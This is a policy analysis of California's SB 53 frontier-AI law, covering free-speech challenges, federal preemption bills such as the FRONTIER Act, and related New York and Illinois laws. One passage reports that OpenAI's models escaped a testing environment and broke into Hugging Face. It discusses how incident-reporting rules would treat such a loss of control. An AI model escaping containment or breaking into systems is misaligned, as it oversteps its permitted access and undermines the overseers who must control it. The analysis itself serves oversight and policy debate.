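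The Justice Department did something similar in Minnesota. On 27 July xAI challenged a state ban on AI tools that create realistic nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation, arguing that it restricts protected speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the department had backed the company. The court refused to block the law on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the main reasons were that xAI had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day.

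The ruling did not decide whether the ban violates the First Amendment, but its reasoning about delay would help California. A developer seeking an emergency injunction against SB 53 now would have to explain why it had complied for most of a year without suing, though it could still win an ordinary lawsuit.

### Whether SB 53 compels speech

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. This compelled-speech argument fits SB 53 better than the order's other arguments.

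States have the most freedom when they require a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers who advertised "no win, no fee" services to warn clients that they might still owe court costs. Such a rule is usually valid if it covers purely factual and uncontroversial information, is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, and is not unduly burdensome. If a state instead makes a company give opinions on a disputed subject, a court may apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is difficult.

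California lost two cases of this kind in 2024, both in the federal appeals court that would hear a challenge to SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a requirement that online businesses report on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material and plan how to reduce that risk.

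The law in the second case closely resembles SB 53. Both make a company write down how its product might hurt people and what it will do about it. A large developer that thinks the whole subject is speculative, which is the view taken in the leaked order, still has to discuss it. That developer could reasonably deny that the information is "uncontroversial".

But California has a good answer. In both 2024 cases, the supposed harm came from what people would read or watch, and the court worried that the state was pressing companies to suppress lawful speech. SB 53 addresses deaths, injuries and property damage, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone could find in a similar form without an AI model. The act also lets a company write that its model poses little risk if it honestly believes so.

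xAI made a broader claim in Colorado, that an AI model is itself a form of protected expression, as LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) reports. Even if courts accepted this, it would do more damage to a law that pushes companies to change a model's answers than to one that makes them describe their safety tests.

The risk is therefore uneven across the act:

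- The safety frameworks and the published summaries of risk assessments are the most exposed, because they require judgment about a disputed danger.
- The summaries that large developers send to OES about models used internally are somewhat exposed too. They are confidential, but the children's safety reports in *NetChoice* were not written for the public either.
- Incident reports are much safer. They mostly record what happened and when, as companies already do for regulators after industrial accidents. The basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's intended uses and languages, are safer still.
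- The whistleblower protections and CalCompute barely raise the issue, since neither makes a developer publish anything about risk.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. States can punish commercial deception, but the ban could cover a scientist's opinion about a future danger, which is not advertising. The act reduces this problem by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith.

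California would probably keep its incident-reporting rules, but either side could win a case over the frameworks. If the state lost that case, it would lose the act's central provisions, though the severability clause should keep the rest in force.

No frontier developer is known to have challenged SB 53 in court. Most of the leading companies published safety frameworks before the law required them, so they have little to gain from a lawsuit. A developer could instead challenge the act in its defense if California enforced it. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI over its cybersecurity incidents, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It is unclear whether the suit relies on SB 53. If it does, OpenAI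 could raise a First Amendment defense, although it had welcomed the law and recently asked the state to strengthen it.

### Whether the September 2026 accord counts as a federal standard

On 29 September 2026, a year to the day after Newsom signed SB 53, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI and that the commitments are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

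The accord almost certainly does not count as a federal standard under SB 53. Being voluntary would not by itself disqualify it, since OES may designate voluntary guidance, but a set of promises signed by companies, like a CAISI testing agreement, is hard to classify as a law, regulation or guidance document. SB 53 also accepts a federal substitute only for its incident reporting duty, and the commitments that Reuters described cover safety teams, audits and internal controls rather than incident reporting.

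The standards due in January could change this. If a federal agency published them as guidance, and they included incident-reporting rules that met SB 53's tests, OES could designate them.

The accord does not fit the act's exception for federal contracts either. Voluntary commitments are probably not a contract, and a company can hire an auditor without breaking any of SB 53's rules.

The accord could give California more to enforce. If a large developer writes its promise to hire an auditor into its SB 53 framework, the Attorney General can fine it for breaking that promise. A company that leaves the promise out could still violate the ban on misleading statements if it misleads the public about how it is managing catastrophic risk. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments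 are consistent with their duties under state law.

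## Whether SB 53 spurred a national law or provoked preemption

By early December 2026 Congress had neither passed a national law on frontier AI safety nor overridden SB 53. The main federal bill on the subject, the FRONTIER Act, would impose duties much like SB 53's on developers across the country and stop states from adding their own. The bill fits both the supporters' prediction that SB 53 would lead to a national law and the critics' prediction that it would lead to preemption, but it is harder to show that SB 53 caused the bill.

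### The defense bill and the White House's proposals

Republicans in Washington returned to preemption seven weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. News emerged on 17 November 2025 that House Republican leaders were considering a ban on state AI laws in the annual defense bill, according to the Center for American Progress. Congress passes that bill every year, so a ban attached to it might have become law without a separate vote. President Trump called that month for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

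S&P Global (2025) reported that by 2 December, Senator Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were also backing a moratorium, either in the defense bill or by executive order. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had lobbied against SB 53, estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. SB 53 could account for very little of that saving, since it covers only the few companies that train the largest models. Congress passed the defense bill without the moratorium, and Trump signed his executive order instead.

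This attempt largely repeated the one in the summer, when Cruz and Trump had also supported the moratorium and its backers had tried to attach it to a larger bill. The leaked draft of the executive order criticized SB 53, which is better evidence that the act had annoyed the White House, but the final order left the criticism out.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as a lean document with seven aims, one of which was to preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws. The trade publication Biometric Update called the approach more nuanced than blanket preemption. That month Senator Blackburn, whose amendment had killed the moratorium, released a draft bill that also sought to avoid a patchwork of state laws. The law firm Proskauer found that the two proposals differed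 on preemption and liability. Blackburn's draft would have had the Energy Department study frontier risks, including loss of control. The draft was consistent with her earlier position, since she had never opposed preemption that came with federal protections.

Anthropic's Mythos model then changed the debate. The company restricted the model's release in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. CSIS reports that Mythos could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems by itself. The White House briefly considered requiring a government review before companies released such models, but Trump's order in June made the review voluntary. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable models. Bullock writes that this effectively forced the company to withdraw one of them, Fable 5, from the public entirely.

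### How the federal bills compare with SB 53

On 4 June 2026 Representative Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock. On 23 July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, based on the same framework (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)).

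Bullock found that parts of the June draft's transparency section repeat SB 53 almost word for word. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describe the draft's main duties, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out those in the July bill.

| | SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
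|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Smallest developer covered | No minimum revenue | Revenue over $50 million | No minimum revenue |
| Developers with heavier duties | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $500 million | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Catastrophic risk | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident | Similar harm, not limited to a single incident | Similar harm in a single incident |
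| Safety framework | Publish and follow it | Same, and the Commerce Department may set minimum quality | Same, and the Commerce Department must set minimum requirements |
| Outside audits | None | Every six months | Every year, with ongoing assessment of the very largest developers |
| Incident reports | To OES within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in danger | To CAISI, with the same deadlines | To a new Commerce Department official |
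| Theft of model weights, or loss of control | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Reportable without injury | Reportable without injury |
| Maximum ordinary fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

The biggest addition in the June draft is the audits. CAISI would license private auditing organizations, and large developers would have to hire one to check whether they had obeyed the law and whether their safeguards were good enough. Bullock saw a gap because the draft did not clearly require a company to fix whatever the auditors found inadequate.

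The July bill partly fills that gap. Auditors would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. If they decided a catastrophe might be imminent, they would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's development or use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day. But only developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development would need these assessments. SB 53 gives California no comparable power to stop a model.

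The federal bills would also cover more incidents than SB 53. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, since nobody died or was injured. The July bill would count it as a loss of control. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the bill's sponsors, cited an escape that same week as the kind of incident that should not be kept secret.

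SB 53 does more for whistleblowers. The June draft covered contractors, whom California had dropped, but it protected only people who reported a violation of federal law. SB 53 protects employees who warn of a serious danger even if it breaks no law. The sponsors' summary of the July bill contains no whistleblower section.

### Whether California could still enforce SB 53

The June draft would have barred states for three years from passing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* places this ban in Section 121. The draft defined development as what a developer does to a model before deploying it, including training, testing and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could have kept general laws and laws about what happens on or after deployment.

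The sponsors meant the bar to cover SB 53. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the draft would "federalize", and used "preempt" for others, such as a California law on disclosing training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the bill made no such distinction. Under either term, California would have lost the power to enforce any law the bar covered.

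The wording might have left more of SB 53 in force than the sponsors intended. California would probably have lost the framework requirement, because a framework mostly describes how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it. The outcome for incident reports is less clear, because a duty to report the theft of weights from a model that has been on sale for a year does not obviously regulate development. Transparency reports fall between the two, since a company publishes them when it releases a model but fills them with the results of earlier tests. The rules on CalCompute would almost certainly have survived, and the whistleblower protections might have too.

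Judges may not have accepted such fine distinctions. Bullock notes that no existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", but that courts have usually looked at what a state law does rather than how its drafters framed it. He expected them to strike down any law that companies could obey only by changing how they developed models. Preemption would then have reached well beyond frontier safety, to Colorado's new law on automated decisions and parts of a Texas law against developing AI to make child sexual abuse material.

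California would have kept a role in enforcement. The draft let state attorneys general receive the companies' confidential reports and, in some circumstances, sue under the federal law. DLA Piper notes that the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years, along with the federal preemption. California could then have resumed enforcing SB 53.

Critics worried more about laws that states had not yet written. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it would block whatever states might pass between 2027 and 2029 as models became more dangerous. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn a minimum standard into a federal maximum. That week, his group had begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's state against preemption. Bullock would have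 accepted Congress replacing state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with federal ones if it left other state laws alone.

The July bill comes close to that trade. It limits preemption to those three subjects, and only as they concern catastrophic risk from frontier models. According to the sponsors' summary, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in these areas. The same passage says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, so California might not be able to keep enforcing its law even though the bar is on "new" obligations. The summary gives no end date for the bar. If the bar is permanent, California would lose less authority than under the June draft but would not regain it after three years.

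### Where the federal bills stand

The House referred the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act was one of the 11.

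Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was one on electricity costs. Neither chamber appears to have voted on the FRONTIER Act by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

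Preemption is hard to pass because it has become a bargain between people who want different things from it. Jung argues that overriding state AI laws will take a bipartisan compromise, partly because of the Senate's 60-vote threshold. The duties that attract Democrats may put off the White House, which had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that Trump still opposed regulation. The House Democrats' AI commission, meanwhile, had opposed the June draft within hours.

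### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before Wiener had added any transparency rules to SB 53, so it did not get the idea from California. The New Republic is therefore only partly right to describe SB 53 as having been replicated in New York.

SB 53 influenced New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in amended form in December 2025, after California's law had been enacted. CSIS notes that the signed text dropped a requirement for outside audits, which had met fierce opposition. Maximum fines for repeat violations fell from $30 million to $3 million. Bullock describes the transparency provisions of the two laws as substantially identical. Hochul might have weakened the bill anyway under industry pressure, but SB 53 gave her a finished text to use as a model.

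New York kept some differences from SB 53. The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, requires large developers to file details of their ownership with the state, and lets the Department of Financial Services write rules, but it has no whistleblower protection.

Illinois is a clearer case of a state building on SB 53. Its SB 315 has the same basic structure of published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection. It also requires the outside audits that California and New York had dropped. Bullock doubts the audits will work well, because the companies choose and pay the auditors and the law gives no state agency explicit power to set standards for them. Auditors could therefore compete to be the least demanding.

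The three states have therefore copied each other's structure and changed the details, much as the Center for Data Innovation predicted. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so developers have not yet had to obey all three at once. Obernolte and Trahan were responding to a patchwork of laws that mostly had not taken effect.

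CSIS compared these laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and with SB 1047, and found that the strictest approaches had failed while those closer to existing company practice had become law. Illinois's audit requirement is an exception. The pattern suggests that SB 53 spread partly because companies found it acceptable, which would also make it easier for Congress to adopt parts of it.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger California law

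On 21 August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to add to SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. It also wanted stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

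A year earlier, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let companies satisfy state rules through federal agreements. Now it wanted the state to require more, while a federal bill was waiting in committee. The Great American AI Act would have blocked the monitoring requirement OpenAI wanted, because a duty to monitor a model during training clearly regulates development. The FRONTIER Act might allow it, because monitoring is not one of the three subjects on which that bill would restrict the states, though reporting the results would be.

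Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could form a "moat" around OpenAI by raising costs for smaller rivals, though he accepted that advanced models might need these protections. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay, and in 2025 it had warned that young companies could not absorb such expenses. The objection would be strongest if California applied the duties to every frontier developer, because applying them only above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would exempt start-ups.

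A change like this could become a national rule without Congress. If California adopted it and New York and Illinois passed compatible versions, the leading developers would have to meet it for all their models, because nobody trains a separate model for each state. But the states would have to keep their texts aligned, and they have not done so even on the deadline for incident reports. California's legislative session also ended ten days after OpenAI's post, leaving almost no time to act in 2026.

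### Whether SB 53 would make a good federal standard

Wiener told a Washington conference in February 2026 that SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He thought it was too early to judge how well the act worked, since it had been in force for only a month. He also said California might bring back outside audits under its next governor.

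Before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that SB 53 was a good first step for a state but would be "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. SB 53 was therefore part of the debate about a federal standard within three months of becoming law.

The group found four gaps in the act. Nobody regularly checks whether companies keep their promises, so the state would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The act sets no minimum for what a company must promise, no agency can update the rules, and the government has no emergency power if a model turns out to be dangerous. A company that found a catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have to reduce it only if its own framework committed it to do so.

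Some evidence supports the complaint about minimum standards. Bullock reports that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its safeguards in general terms, and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide.

The argument about updating is the most persuasive because it holds even if SB 53 is a good state law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can amend the act whenever it likes, while Congress can take years to amend a law that everyone agrees is out of date. So the same text would age worse as a federal law, especially if states could not add to it.

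The FRONTIER Act responds to most of these points with its audits, minimum requirements and emergency orders. It does less to keep the rules up to date. A Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, which would reduce the number of developers covered, but the sponsors' summary mentions no power to lower them. If companies learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to act again.

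SB 53's value as a national standard also depends on whether states could exceed it. If they could not, Illinois would lose its audits. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, opposed the June draft and argued that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. A federal copy of SB 53 that overrode state laws would fail that test.

### What can be attributed to SB 53

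The clearest effect of SB 53 is on the wording of other laws. The June draft used California's combination of 15-day and 24-hour reporting deadlines, while New York and Illinois both chose 72 hours. Together with the passages that Bullock found nearly identical, this is strong evidence that the drafters worked from SB 53. Some other similarities are weak evidence, such as the threshold of 10^26 operations, which goes back to an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023.

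Congress could have found ideas like SB 53's elsewhere. New York had its own bill, most leading companies already published frameworks, and Anthropic had proposed a transparency law in 2025 meant for any level of government. Even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53, a federal bill on frontier safety would probably have required published frameworks, but it would have been less likely to use SB 53's deadlines and definitions.

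SB 53 does less to explain why Congress had a bipartisan bill. Trahan credited Mythos. Obernolte had called for pairing preemption with federal rules in February 2025, when SB 53 was at an early stage. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote in its newsletter that it was probably no coincidence that the June draft followed so soon after Illinois's legislature passed SB 315. That would fit the theory that industry and Congress seek a single national rule once several states have acted. But the sponsors had been negotiating for months by then, so Illinois may have affected when the draft was released more than the decision to write a bill.

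The claim that SB 53 provoked preemption is even weaker, because the campaign for a moratorium began before the bill had any transparency rules. The November attempt and the executive order would very likely have happened without SB 53. Trahan came to accept preemption in 2026, but she cited a new AI model as her reason, not California's law.

SB 53 may have changed what supporters of preemption had to offer in exchange for it. In 2025 Cruz proposed suspending state laws without offering federal safety rules in return. A year later Obernolte was sponsoring requirements for audits and incident reports, with fines of a million dollars a day. The main reason for the change is probably that the moratorium lost 99 to 1 and any separate bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate. But once California, New York and Illinois had passed laws, Democrats could insist that a federal replacement keep those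 states' protections, and Trahan's office defended the June draft on the ground that it did.
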